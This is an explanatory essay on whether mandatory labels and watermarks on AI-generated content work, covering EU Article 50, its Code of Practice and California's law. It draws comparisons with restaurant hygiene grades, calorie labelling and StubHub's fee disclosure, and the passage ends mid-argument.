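# Do mandatory labels on AI output change behaviour, or move demand to unlabelled providers?

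## What the labelling rules require and how they could fail

AI labelling laws require companies and publishers to identify text, images, audio and video that AI has generated or altered. The European Union, China and California have such laws in force. The EU's law is meant to help people recognise AI content and so reduce the risk of deception and manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

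A labelling rule can fail in several ways. A provider, meaning the company or person that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, may ignore the rule, which is non-compliance. Users may move from a complying provider to one that does not comply or that the law does not cover, which is substitution. Or they may stay with their provider and defeat the rule, for instance by stripping the mark from an image before posting it, which is circumvention. Substitution and circumvention together make up displacement, meaning activity that continues outside the rule's reach because of the rule.

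A regulator can detect non-compliance by testing a provider's output, and can fine the provider. Displacement is harder to detect, because every provider the regulator inspects may be marking its output correctly while the users who most wanted an unmarked tool have gone elsewhere. The rules can also fail without anyone evading them, if the mark is never turned into a notice that people see.

### Visible labels and machine-readable marks

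A visible label is a notice that people can see, such as a line under a video stating that AI made it. A machine-readable mark is a signal in or attached to AI output that software can detect but people normally cannot. These marks come in two main kinds.

Provenance metadata is a signed record attached to a file, stating how the file was made. The main standard is C2PA, also called Content Credentials. Software can use the digital signature to confirm who issued the record and that nobody has altered it since. But the record is separate from the image itself, so a screenshot, which creates a new file, does not include it.

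A watermark is a pattern embedded in the words, pixels or sound itself. It may consist of tiny changes to an image's pixel values or a statistical bias in a text's choice of words. A watermark is harder to remove than metadata, but reading it usually requires a matching detector, so a platform that receives an image of unknown origin may have to try one provider's detector after another.

Lawmakers have not always distinguished between watermarks, metadata and visible notices. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 49 American and EU policy documents from 2022 to the start of 2025, most of them bills that never passed, and found that the terminology varied between them. In wider debate, people often use "AI watermarking" loosely to cover all three.

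For most people, a machine-readable mark becomes a visible label through a platform. The provider's system marks an image as it creates it, and somebody posts the image. If the platform's software checks for a mark and the mark is still intact, the platform displays a label, which viewers may not notice. No single party controls the whole process. Whoever publishes the image can also add a visible label directly. EU law relies on both methods and makes different parties responsible for each.

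### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes four transparency duties. The European Commission's *Article 50* page gives the wording as amended in July 2026. Chatbots must make clear that they are machines unless this is obvious, and anyone who uses emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must inform the people exposed to it. The other two duties concern labelling AI output.

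The first duty, in Article 50(2), falls on providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text. They must ensure that the output carries a machine-readable mark and that others can detect it as artificial. The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", with allowance for cost and the state of the art. The duty does not cover systems that merely assist with standard editing or that leave the user's input substantially unchanged. The Commission's final guidelines of 20 July 2026 widened the exclusions. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), these now include translations, source code, short outputs and material that passes only between machines. A narrow exemption also covers business and industrial use if the output is not meant to leave the organisation, the system runs in a controlled environment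 and safeguards against misuse are in place.

The Act applies to foreign providers if people use their system's output in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The guidelines exempt providers whose output arrives there only through incidental or unforeseeable use. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's servers, raise separate questions about what the Act covers.

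The second duty falls on deployers, which EU law defines as anyone who uses an AI system other than in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. Article 50(4) requires them to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The guidelines interpret "existing" broadly, so a photorealistic portrait of an invented person qualifies because such a person could plausibly exist. In advertising, a real product in front of an AI-generated background needs no label, but an AI image that makes the product look better than it is does need one. Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional face lighter rules, under which the disclosure must not spoil the work.

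Deployers must also label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, public health, consumer safety and economic affairs. Text is exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Under the European Commission's standard for review, someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance, and a spell-check does not count. A newspaper whose editors check AI drafts this way and take responsibility for them can publish them without a label. The duty therefore covers mostly text that nobody has properly read before publication, and the publishers of such text seem the least likely to label it.

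A deployer also cannot rely on the provider's marking. For deepfakes, people must be able to perceive the disclosure without special tools or extra steps, so a hidden watermark does not meet the requirement.

The personal-use exemption leaves a considerable gap. The Act does not cover someone who makes a deepfake in a private capacity and spreads it on social media, an example the Commission itself gives. Someone who regularly earns money from such activity does count as a deployer. Platforms that only carry content made by others are not deployers. The guidelines strongly encourage them to support labelling but do not require it, whereas China's mandate also binds platforms.

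Suppose a private individual makes a fake video of a local politician and posts it. The provider had to mark the file, but Article 50 doesn't require the individual to disclose anything or the platform to read the mark. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the very largest platforms to manage risks, but whether viewers see a label on this video depends largely on the platform's own policy.

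Fines for breaches of Article 50 run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, points out that the ceiling is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. The lower ceiling also applies to "small mid-caps", the next size of firm up. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million thus risks at most €60,000. Scaling the fines this way is understandable, but it makes the threat weakest for small providers, which are one obvious option for users who want unmarked output. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, including the best-known chatbots, as well as systems built into the largest platforms and search engines.

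Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union law that amended the Act in July, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty for systems already on the market before 2 August. Deployers had no such extension, though they need not label deepfakes they generated before August. For public-interest text, the duty depends on the publication date, so an AI draft generated before August but published in September needed a label unless an editor had taken responsibility for it.

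### The Code of Practice

Article 50 sets goals but does not specify the technical methods for meeting them. The detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which six independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 June 2026. In July the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, judged the Code adequate for demonstrating compliance. A company that signs can cite the Code to regulators anywhere in the EU, though signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show by other means that its methods are good enough, and it may face more requests for information.

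The first section of the Code, which covers providers, is based on the premise that no single marking technique yet meets all four legal requirements. Signatories must therefore apply at least two layers of marking, digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, to images, audio, video and formatted documents. Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), which includes many product reviews and social media comments, needs no watermark because current methods cannot mark it with even basic reliability.

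Providers may also keep a log or a compact "fingerprint" of what the system has produced and check suspect content against it. They may add forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI generation in unmarked content. Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider forensic detection mature enough to satisfy the law, and logging or fingerprinting alone does not satisfy it either. If a user removes the marks, there is currently no dependable backup.

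Marks are useless without detectors, and the Code requires signatories to offer detection, free of charge in nearly all cases. By 2 February 2027 they must also adopt a way for detection tools to work across providers, so that a platform or fact-checker should not have to try each detector in turn. For text, however, signatories may restrict detection to verified experts with a legitimate need, because text watermarks are less reliable. The Code's examples of such experts include regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, but not online platforms. If providers apply this restriction strictly, platforms may rarely be able to detect marked text and tell viewers about it.

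Several provisions deal with the removal of marks. Signatories have to test their marks against ordinary handling, such as cropping, compression, screenshots, paraphrasing and round-trip translation, and against deliberate attack. Their terms of use must prohibit tampering with metadata, and signatories may not market tools for circumventing the marks. Signatories that run a platform or search engine are only "encouraged" to make sure that metadata survives there. The Code uses "encouraged" for voluntary measures and "will" for those that regulators monitor.

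The second section is for deployers and mainly concerns the visible label. The label's main element is the capital letters "AI", and the EU supplies free icons that add the word "generated" or "modified". In user tests in several member states, the versions with the extra word were significantly more noticeable and clearer. The label has to be recognisable when someone first encounters the content, without a click, and in video it should reappear after interruptions.

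About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, roughly half of them small and recent companies, according to the European Commission (2026). By 18 November the number was 266, of which 103 had signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section. The provider list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes image models. It does not include xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, the image generator Midjourney or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Providers may comply without signing, so absence from the list is not evidence of a breach. The signatories make many of the most widely used tools, so the first condition for a marking rule, that large providers take part at all, looks largely met on paper.

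California's law, SB 942 as amended by AB 853, took effect in the same week as Article 50. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, it is narrower than Article 50. It applies to publicly accessible generative AI systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users, wherever those users are, and covers images, video and audio but not text. The civil penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The size threshold makes the law easier to enforce but exempts every small provider.

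### Who gains and who pays

Most familiar labels inform the person who buys the product. A shopper who finds the sugar content on a cereal box useful has some reason to prefer a labelled box. A label on AI output instead informs the audience, such as a teacher, an employer, a voter or someone looking at photographs of a holiday flat. The tool's customer already knows that AI produced the text or picture, so the label is at best neutral for them, and it may reveal something they want to hide. For example, it could show that a student handed in a generated essay, or that a landlord used AI to alter the view from a balcony.

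Customers have a motive to leave providers that mark their output, which gives providers a motive not to mark it. Fábrega and colleagues argue that disclosure is unlikely to suit providers' business interests, since providers may expect it to discourage use. They cite reports that OpenAI held back a watermark for ChatGPT in 2024 partly for this reason. This is an argument for making marking a legal duty, because when every provider must mark, none loses customers to the others by doing so. But the duty protects providers only from competitors that the law also covers, and the provider of a single capable tool outside the law can advertise that its output is unmarked.

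Much AI output never reaches an audience that would care whether it was marked. People who ask for recipes, summaries of long emails or advice about a boiler would not notice any disadvantage from a mark, so they have little reason to switch to an unmarked tool. Some customers want a mark, such as a picture agency that has to tell its clients what it is selling, or a company with its own disclosure duties. Switching also has drawbacks, especially if the unmarked tool is worse or the user has years of work stored in the old one. We can therefore identify who has a reason to leave, but not how many will. Very few users might leave, or a great many might in particular trades.

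### The chain as a product

The route from mark to viewer can be written as a multiplication. Take all AI-made items that reach an audience through platforms, and ask what share end up with a label that a viewer notices:

noticed share = s × (1 − r) × (1 − x) × d × n

The values in the table are invented, to show how the formula behaves. They are not estimates.

| Factor | Meaning | Invented value | What EU rules do about it |
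|---|---|---|---|
| s | Share of items made with complying tools, before anyone reacts to the rule | 0.8 | Legal duty on providers, with fines |
| r | Share of those items whose makers switch to a tool that leaves no mark | 0.05 | Duty extends to foreign providers serving the EU |
| x | Share of the remaining items whose mark someone removes | 0.10 | Robustness tests; signatories may not market removal tools |
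| d | Share of still-marked items that platforms label | 0.6 | Encouragement only |
| n | Share of labelled items whose label viewers notice | 0.5 | Design standards for deployers' own labels |

Non-compliance lowers s, substitution raises r and circumvention raises x. With these numbers the product is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.21, so about 21 of every 100 items reach their audience with a label that someone notices. The share is this low even though four of the five factors are between 0.6 and 0.95.

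If switching doubles from 5% to 10%, the result falls only to about 19 per 100, because it is multiplied by the share of users who stay, which drops only from 0.95 to 0.90. If platforms instead label 90% of marked items rather than 60%, the result rises to about 31. Switching alone would cancel that gain only if r rose from 5% to about 37%. As long as few people switch, the total depends far more on platforms and label design, which Article 50 constrains least, than on whether users stay with marked tools.

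The formula leaves some things out. Deployers who add a visible label by hand bypass the middle of the chain, so the true total is somewhat higher. Noticing a label also doesn't mean that a reader will believe something different because of it. And labelling may affect how people judge the 79 items without a noticed label, if they come to trust whatever has no label.

A more serious problem is that the formula treats all items alike because its factors are averages, while switching is unlikely to be spread evenly. People who mean to deceive have the strongest reason to seek out an unmarked tool, because a label would defeat their purpose, whereas someone making birthday cards has no such reason.

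In the same invented example, 80 of 100 items come from complying tools. Suppose 4 of those 80 are deceptive. If switching and removal happen at random, about one of the four will carry a label that someone notices. If all four deceivers switch and nobody else does, the switching rate is still 5% (4 in 80) and there are still about 21 noticed labels per 100 items, but all of them are on harmless items. A measured switching rate of 5% is therefore compatible with a rule that exposes a quarter of the deceptive material from these tools and with a rule that exposes none of it.

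## Restaurant hygiene grades and calorie counts

People may notice a label and still not change their behaviour. Food regulation provides a lot of evidence on how often this happens, because many governments require restaurants to display a hygiene grade at the entrance or calorie counts on the menu. Customers see these notices while deciding where or what to eat, and researchers can compare them with data on sales, inspections and illness.

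The evidence is useful mainly for judging whether people ignore labels, and less so for judging whether labels move demand to unlabelled providers. A diner who doesn't want to know the calories in a burger can ignore the number, so they don't need to find a restaurant that doesn't list it.

### Letter grades in Los Angeles County

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's governing board voted to put hygiene grades in restaurant windows, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. The county had inspected restaurants for years without showing customers the results. Under the new rule, every inspection ended with a card showing an A for 90 to 100 points, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, or just the numerical score if it was below 70.

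*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) studied the change using inspection results, confidential sales-tax records and hospital admissions. Its main sample covered 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Inspectors arrived at random times, so some restaurants received their first card months before others. Those still waiting served as a comparison group for revenue. The county's 88 incorporated cities could each decide whether to make display compulsory. Where a city had not yet done so, restaurants received a card but did not have to show it.

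Before the grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. After display became compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by about 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. The average restaurant took in roughly $260,000 a year, so an A added nearly $15,000 to annual revenue. Customers evidently cared about hygiene but had lacked a way to judge it.

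The pattern was different where display was optional. Restaurants with an A gained 3.3%, but the estimates for an A, a B, a C and no grade did not differ significantly from one another. Jin and Leslie suggest that news coverage had led people to think display was compulsory everywhere, so they assumed that a restaurant without a grade card had not been inspected yet. A restaurant with a B could therefore choose not to display its card and be taken for a better one. People may misread a missing AI label in the same way.

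Inspection scores rose too, from an average of around 75 in 1996 to about 90 at the end of 1998. Jin and Leslie attributed most of that rise to two changes in the county's scoring rules, about 8 points to the first and 2 to the second. They estimated that compulsory cards added 4.4 points, or 5.3%, and optional cards 3.25 points. They warned against concluding from this small gap that a standard card is enough and compulsion adds little, since restaurants in the optional cities may have been preparing for a compulsory rule.

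The score estimate is weaker than the revenue estimate. Every restaurant inspected after mid-January 1998 received a card, so there was no ungraded group for comparison, and the television report had put kitchens and inspectors under pressure at the same time. The cards also seem to have changed how inspectors behaved. The distribution of scores was smooth before 1998, but afterwards it had a large spike at exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely explanation was that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short.

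This makes later increases in grades hard to interpret. The share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% at the start of the programme to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, but an unknown part of that growth may be due to leniency. In New York, inspectors differed so much from one another that the city's grades were unreliable, according to Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which drew on more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions.

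### The disputed fall in food poisoning

Researchers could use hospital records to check whether restaurants had become cleaner or inspectors more lenient. In 1998 admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County, while they rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Admissions for other digestive disorders rose by 2.9% in Los Angeles, so people were not simply going to hospital less. Using a statistical model, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory cards reduced admissions for food-related digestive illness by 20%. They calculated that customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not account for the whole reduction, which implied that restaurants had become cleaner.

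Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the study reported the 20% figure. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness result in 61% of the adoption debates it identified. Ho and colleagues had believed the result and planned to build on it in a randomised trial of grading in Seattle. When they could not see how such a trial would detect even a 20% effect, they went back to the Californian data. They extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which doctors and laboratories must report by law.

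The longer records include one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, in Southern California. It peaked around 1994 and apparently came mainly from one large egg ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety procedures, and cases then fell for years across the region. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, after the peak, and their comparison area was the rest of California, including northern counties that the outbreak had spared. The last part of the regional decline therefore looked like an effect of the grade cards.

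Neighbouring Orange County had no restaurant grading, yet its reported salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, against 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, applying the original model to the other Southern Californian counties as if they had introduced grade cards in 1998. None had changed its grading policy, but the model produced "effects" about as large as the one for Los Angeles.

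The second fault was in the model. The intended comparison takes the change in food-borne admissions in Los Angeles and subtracts the change elsewhere, to remove anything that affected food-borne illness generally. It then subtracts the same difference for other digestive disorders, to remove anything peculiar to Los Angeles hospitals. The original model let food-borne and other digestive admissions follow separate trends in Los Angeles but forced them to share one trend in the comparison area. Food-borne admissions there were falling and other digestive admissions were rising, so the shared trend fitted neither.

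Ho and colleagues illustrated the problem using the rest of Southern California as the comparison area. The figures below are changes in the natural logarithm of admissions after 1998, so −0.19 means a fall of about 17%.

| | Original model | Model with separate trends |
|---|---|---|
| Food-borne, Los Angeles | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Food-borne, rest of Southern California | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Other digestive, Los Angeles | +0.09 | +0.08 |
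| Other digestive, rest of Southern California | −0.05 | +0.09 |
| Estimated effect of grading | −0.28 | +0.02 |

In the right-hand column the two areas changed almost identically, and the effect disappears. (The last row differs slightly from what the rows above it give, because of rounding.)

With the rest of California as the comparison area and the original list of diseases, correcting the model to include separate trends reduced the estimate for compulsory cards from −0.31 to −0.20, which was still statistically significant. The effect disappeared only when Ho and colleagues also accounted for the salmonella outbreak, either by comparing Los Angeles with its neighbours or by adding campylobacter, another very common food-borne infection, so that salmonella made up less of the total.

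Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, stood by their conclusion from comparing Los Angeles with the rest of the state. They confirmed that the decline was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too.

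A spillover from Los Angeles to other counties seems unlikely. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, point out that San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York, so few people would regularly eat in both. Inspectors also needed months to hand out cards to more than 20,000 restaurants. A spillover should have appeared first in Los Angeles and reached other counties later, but the model showed an equal drop everywhere in the first quarter of 1998. By then Jin and Leslie had accepted that the corrected model's results were more trustworthy.

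The 20% figure is no longer supported, and no other estimate has replaced it, but grading may still prevent some illness. Los Angeles hospitals admitted only about 213 people a year for salmonella in the late 1990s, so a single outbreak can distort the count. In an earlier version of their re-analysis, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the better research designs could miss even a substantial effect.

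Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so those still stand. But hospital admissions were the only evidence from outside the inspection system that kitchens had become cleaner. Without that evidence, the 4.4 extra points could reflect better hygiene, more generous marking or both.

### Calorie counts on menus

Calorie labelling has better evidence, including many randomised trials. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health evidence. Sixteen of the studies in the main analysis, with 9,850 participants, randomly assigned people or places to have calorie labels or not. For a meal that would otherwise contain 600 kcal, labels led people to choose 11 kcal less, a reduction of 1.8%, or about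 two almonds according to Cochrane's *Calorie labelling leads to modest reductions in selection and consumption*.

Clarke and colleagues rated this result as high-certainty evidence. They also estimated that people ate 35 kcal less, but with low certainty, because the estimate came from eight smaller studies, mostly short ones in laboratories. They concluded that such small reductions could still matter for public health across a population.

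England's national mandate took effect too late for the review, whose main search ended in August 2021. Since 6 April 2022, cafés, pubs, restaurants and takeaways belonging to businesses with more than 250 employees have had to show calories on their menus. Polden, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling*, questioned 6,578 customers outside 330 outlets in four areas, some in the autumn before the rule took effect and others in the autumn after. They asked what each person had ordered and left uneaten, and looked up the calories in a database of menus.

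Customers bought an average of 1,007 kcal before the mandate and 1,081 kcal after it. Once Polden and colleagues allowed for differences in the customers, outlets and times of day, the increase was 11 kcal, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 27 to a rise of 50. Calories eaten rose by 19 kcal after adjustment, also too small a change to distinguish from zero.

This does not contradict the Cochrane review. A 1.8% cut in a 1,007 kcal purchase is about 18 kcal, which lies within that interval. Polden and colleagues planned their survey to detect a fall of 47 kcal, the estimate in an earlier Cochrane review, and can rule out an effect of that size more confidently than a small one. Their study also had no comparison group outside the mandate, and its first interviews were soon after England lifted its pandemic restrictions. Together, the two studies suggest a small effect at best.

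The survey also helps explain why. The share of customers who said they had noticed calorie information rose from 16.5% to 31.8%, so about two-thirds still had not noticed any. Among those who had, 22% said they used it, which comes to 209 of the 3,270 people interviewed after the mandate, or 6.4%, compared with 2.3% before. The mandate thus added about four users per 100 customers, and each of them would have to cut roughly 270 kcal from a meal to lower the average by 11 kcal.

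Customers underestimated the calories in their meals both before and after the mandate, but by about 61 kcal less afterwards, on the adjusted figures. This improvement did not measurably change what they ordered.

Restaurants were partly responsible for the low noticing rate. In a subset of outlets that the researchers inspected, the share displaying calories rose from 21% to 80%, but only 15% met every requirement of the regulations. Some displays were hard to find or read. Local authorities encourage a business to comply before they fine it £2,500, a small sum for a company with hundreds of staff. Food Standards Scotland cites audits that found higher compliance elsewhere, with calorie information at 94% of the largest US chains and 95% of outlets in Australia.

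Better compliance might therefore raise the effect. Petimar and colleagues, cited by Polden's team, found that calories purchased fell by 54 kcal per transaction at 104 restaurants of an American fast-food franchise after labelling began. But the pooled estimate from the randomised trials is a better guide to what customers do when labels are in place, because Petimar's study covered only one franchise.

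### What restaurants changed

A calorie label could also work even if few customers read it. If restaurants expect customers to avoid a 1,500 kcal main course, they may shrink or drop it, and then everyone who orders from the menu eats less.

Hughes's *Has mandatory calorie labelling worked?* reports a comparison of the online menus of 78 large operators in England in September 2021 and September 2022. The average item had 9 kcal less after the mandate. Burgers had the largest drop, about 103 kcal, or 11%. Nearly all of the difference came from restaurants replacing dishes. The dishes they removed averaged 458 kcal, and the ones they added averaged 434 kcal. Dishes that stayed on the menu did not change significantly, so there was little sign that chefs had altered recipes or portions.

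The comparison covered only chains that had posted calorie information online both before and after the rule, according to BMJ Group's *Changes primarily due to swapping in slightly lower calorie items*. Those chains may have had less reason than others to hide their figures. The regulations also allow a stated figure to be up to 20% too high or too low, which is 120 kcal on a 600 kcal meal. Menus change every year anyway because of cost and fashion. A fall of 9 kcal could be partly or wholly real, but it is too small to have shown up in the customer survey.

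The researchers suggested that large chains were reluctant to cut portions because of how customers might react. The MRC Epidemiology Unit at Cambridge contrasts this with soft drinks, whose sugar content fell after the UK introduced its Soft Drinks Industry Levy in 2018. Drinks are probably easier to reformulate than burgers. The levy is also a tax on sugar, so a manufacturer saves money by using less of it even if no customer reads the can, whereas a restaurant that makes its burgers smaller gains only if customers notice and approve.

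Restaurants in Los Angeles had a much clearer reason to act, because moving from a B to an A hygiene grade raised revenue by about 5%, and they could clean their kitchens without making the food less appealing.

### The dispute over mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider would expect most disclosure rules to end up like England's calorie counts. They argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), and in a later book, that too much has to go right for disclosure to work. Lawmakers must choose the facts that matter, sellers must present them properly, and buyers must read, understand and apply them, although most never wanted to study the subject. Each new mandate also competes with existing ones for buyers' limited attention. Lawmakers keep adding mandates because they cost the government little and provoke less opposition than a ban or a tax.

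Ben-Shahar and Schneider have called the record of mandatory disclosure a "spectacular failure". According to Ho and colleagues, however, the pair once cited the Los Angeles restaurant grade cards as an example of simplification that worked, and later doubted the reported 20% fall in illness.

The policy scholars Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had already given the main counterargument in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They agree that many disclosure rules fail, but blame how the rules are designed. They think disclosure works when users get information that fits a decision they are already making, at the right moment and in a form they can understand at a glance. Sellers must then notice customers choosing differently and find it worthwhile to improve. Restaurant grades were their model case, and according to Ho and colleagues, the book's account of the grades relied entirely on the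 evidence from Los Angeles.

The revenue data from Los Angeles count against the general claim that buyers don't use mandated information, because diners read the cards and took their money elsewhere. Similar evidence comes from San Francisco, where Dai and Luca (2020) worked with the city and the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. An earlier version of their paper, *Digitizing Disclosure*, reported that posting the scores reduced signs of intended purchases at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the pages of the worst offenders reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to earn a second one. The underlying information was the same in both stages, so the extra response came from making it more noticeable.

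Calorie counts are harder for Fung, Graham and Weil's theory to explain. The number appears beside the dish when customers order, which is about the best possible timing, yet only about one customer in 16 in England reported using it. Fung, Graham and Weil could plausibly answer that the number doesn't fit the decision, because most people in a pub are choosing what they would enjoy, not managing their weight. But if we can only tell whether information fits a decision by seeing whether people use it, the theory can explain any result after the fact and predicts very little.

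Some differences between the two labels were visible in advance, however. A letter grade gives customers an inspector's verdict, and almost nobody wants a dirtier kitchen. With a calorie count, customers have to work out whether 900 calories is a lot, then weigh that against the pleasure of the meal. Polden and colleagues cite American research in which only 64% to 73% of people could state their daily calorie needs accurately, and they suggest that labels marking dishes as low, moderate or high might be easier to use. These differences give the theory some predictive power, since they imply that the hygiene grade should do better, as it did.

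Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is still strong on final outcomes. The Los Angeles rule was meant to make restaurants more hygienic and, ultimately, to prevent illness, but the evidence that it prevented illness has not held up. Sellers can also respond to disclosure in ways that defeat its purpose. Ho and colleagues mention a study by Dranove and colleagues, which concluded that published ratings for heart surgery left patients worse off overall by changing which patients received surgery. The spike at 90 points in Los Angeles is a milder case, in which people raised grades without necessarily improving hygiene.

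An AI label is closer to a calorie count than to a hygiene grade in that it gives a fact and leaves readers to decide whether it matters. But the EU exempts text checked by an editor, so publishers can respond to the rule by changing how they produce articles. If they had articles properly checked to avoid the label, readers would benefit even if few of them noticed labels. Publishers could also do the minimum needed to claim the exemption, much as a restaurant on 89 points could get a higher grade from a lenient inspector.

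## Ticket fees: what happens when one seller discloses and its rivals do not

The American ticket resale market shows what happens to a business that discloses while its competitors do not better than England's calorie rule, which applied to all large restaurant chains at once. StubHub, a resale website for concert and sports tickets, voluntarily began showing full prices, including fees, in 2014 and stopped the following year. In 2025 a federal rule required StubHub and all its competitors to show full prices.

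### StubHub's switch and retreat

StubHub charges buyers a fee on top of the price the ticket's owner sets. Until 2014 it added the fee at checkout, as most rivals did, a practice economists call drip pricing. In January 2014 it began including every charge in the first price a shopper saw. Customers had routinely complained about separate service charges, and StubHub's executives expected competitors to make the same change, according to Sports Business Daily (2015).

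Few competitors followed StubHub in showing full prices. In Marketplace's *StubHub gets snubbed after publishing full prices* (2015), Curtis Cheng, whose company sold tickets through several sites, said shoppers on Google then found StubHub at $100 with fees included and everyone else at around $80 or $90.

Within a few months, brokers (professional ticket resellers) told the *Wall Street Journal* that their StubHub sales had fallen by 15% to 50%. The newspaper later put the company's loss at about 20% of the resale market, according to Hypebot's *StubHub drops all-in pricing as promised ticketing revolution fails to materialize*. Pollstar's *StubHub Ditches All-In Pricing* reported that the chief executive, Chris Tsakalakis, also lost his job over the experiment.

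These figures are rough, because the brokers were describing their own sales and StubHub declined to publish its revenue. StubHub also had other troubles at the time. Pollstar mentions that Ticketmaster, the largest seller of new tickets, was using paperless tickets to keep resale off StubHub, and that thousands of expensive Super Bowl orders on the site had gone unfilled. StubHub later blamed its decision to show full prices, saying consumers had assumed its tickets cost more than its rivals'. But according to BBB National Programs, which runs advertising self-regulation in the US, the company said this while defending its return to hidden fees, so it had a motive to blame full prices.

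On 1 September 2015 StubHub went back to adding fees of 15% to 17% at checkout. Full prices no longer appeared by default, but customers could still turn them on in a preferences menu (Hamilton, 2015, *Why StubHub is tacking on ticket fees again*).

### What the experiment measured

Before changing back, StubHub tested both displays. In the second half of August 2015, it hid fees until checkout from a random half of its US visitors. The other half continued to see full prices, with notices confirming that these included all charges. Both groups faced the same fee of 15% plus any delivery charge, so only the timing of the information differed. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analysed the results, which covered several million visitors.

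Visitors who saw the fees upfront were about 12% less likely to buy anything during the experiment, and they spent about 17% less on average. (Blake and colleagues report these differences as increases of 14.1% and 20.6% in the hidden-fee group.) At least 28% of the gap in revenue arose because people who saw the fee late bought more expensive seats. A percentage fee adds more dollars to a front-row ticket than to one at the back, so hiding it makes the front row look like better value than it is.

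Shoppers in the hidden-fee group were 19% more likely to select a ticket, but 45% less likely to complete the purchase once they reached the page with the total. The fee evidently surprised many of them, but enough paid it that StubHub still made more money by hiding it.

Hiding the fee raised spending by 15% among people who had recently visited the site at least ten times, compared with about 22% among newcomers. This is a weak test of whether regular customers learn to expect the fee, because the site included fees in its prices during those recent visits. The period after 1 September, when everybody saw fees at checkout, is a better test. Buyers who had already had ten days of hidden fees spent about as much per purchase as buyers who were encountering them for the first time.

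StubHub had some warning of this from a 2012 test, in which it showed full prices for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches. People were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for those matches, although the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.076).

Hiding a fee doesn't always raise sales. Blake and colleagues contrast their result with a study by Dertwinkel-Kalt, Köster and Sutter, which followed more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema. When the cinema hid its surcharge for 3D films until checkout, more people began a purchase, but more also abandoned it, and the two effects cancelled out. The results may differ because StubHub's customers were choosing among many seats at different prices, while cinema customers had usually settled on one film.

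The StubHub experiment counted only purchases on StubHub, so it can't show how much demand moved to other sellers. Someone who saw the full price and left may have bought from a rival or may have decided that the concert wasn't worth the money. The brokers' reports suggest that some people did go to rivals, but they don't show how many.

### Why theory was divided

Economic theory gave StubHub's executives some reason for their optimism. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that good sellers will disclose even if no law requires it, and that buyers will treat silence as bad news. Suppose four sites charge fees of $0, $10, $20 and $30, and each can prove its fee at no cost. Buyers who see no fee assume the average, $15, so the sites charging $0 and $10 do better by disclosing. Buyers then know that a silent site charges $20 or $30 and assume $25, so the $20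 site discloses too. Only the $30 site stays silent, and buyers can work out its fee from its silence.

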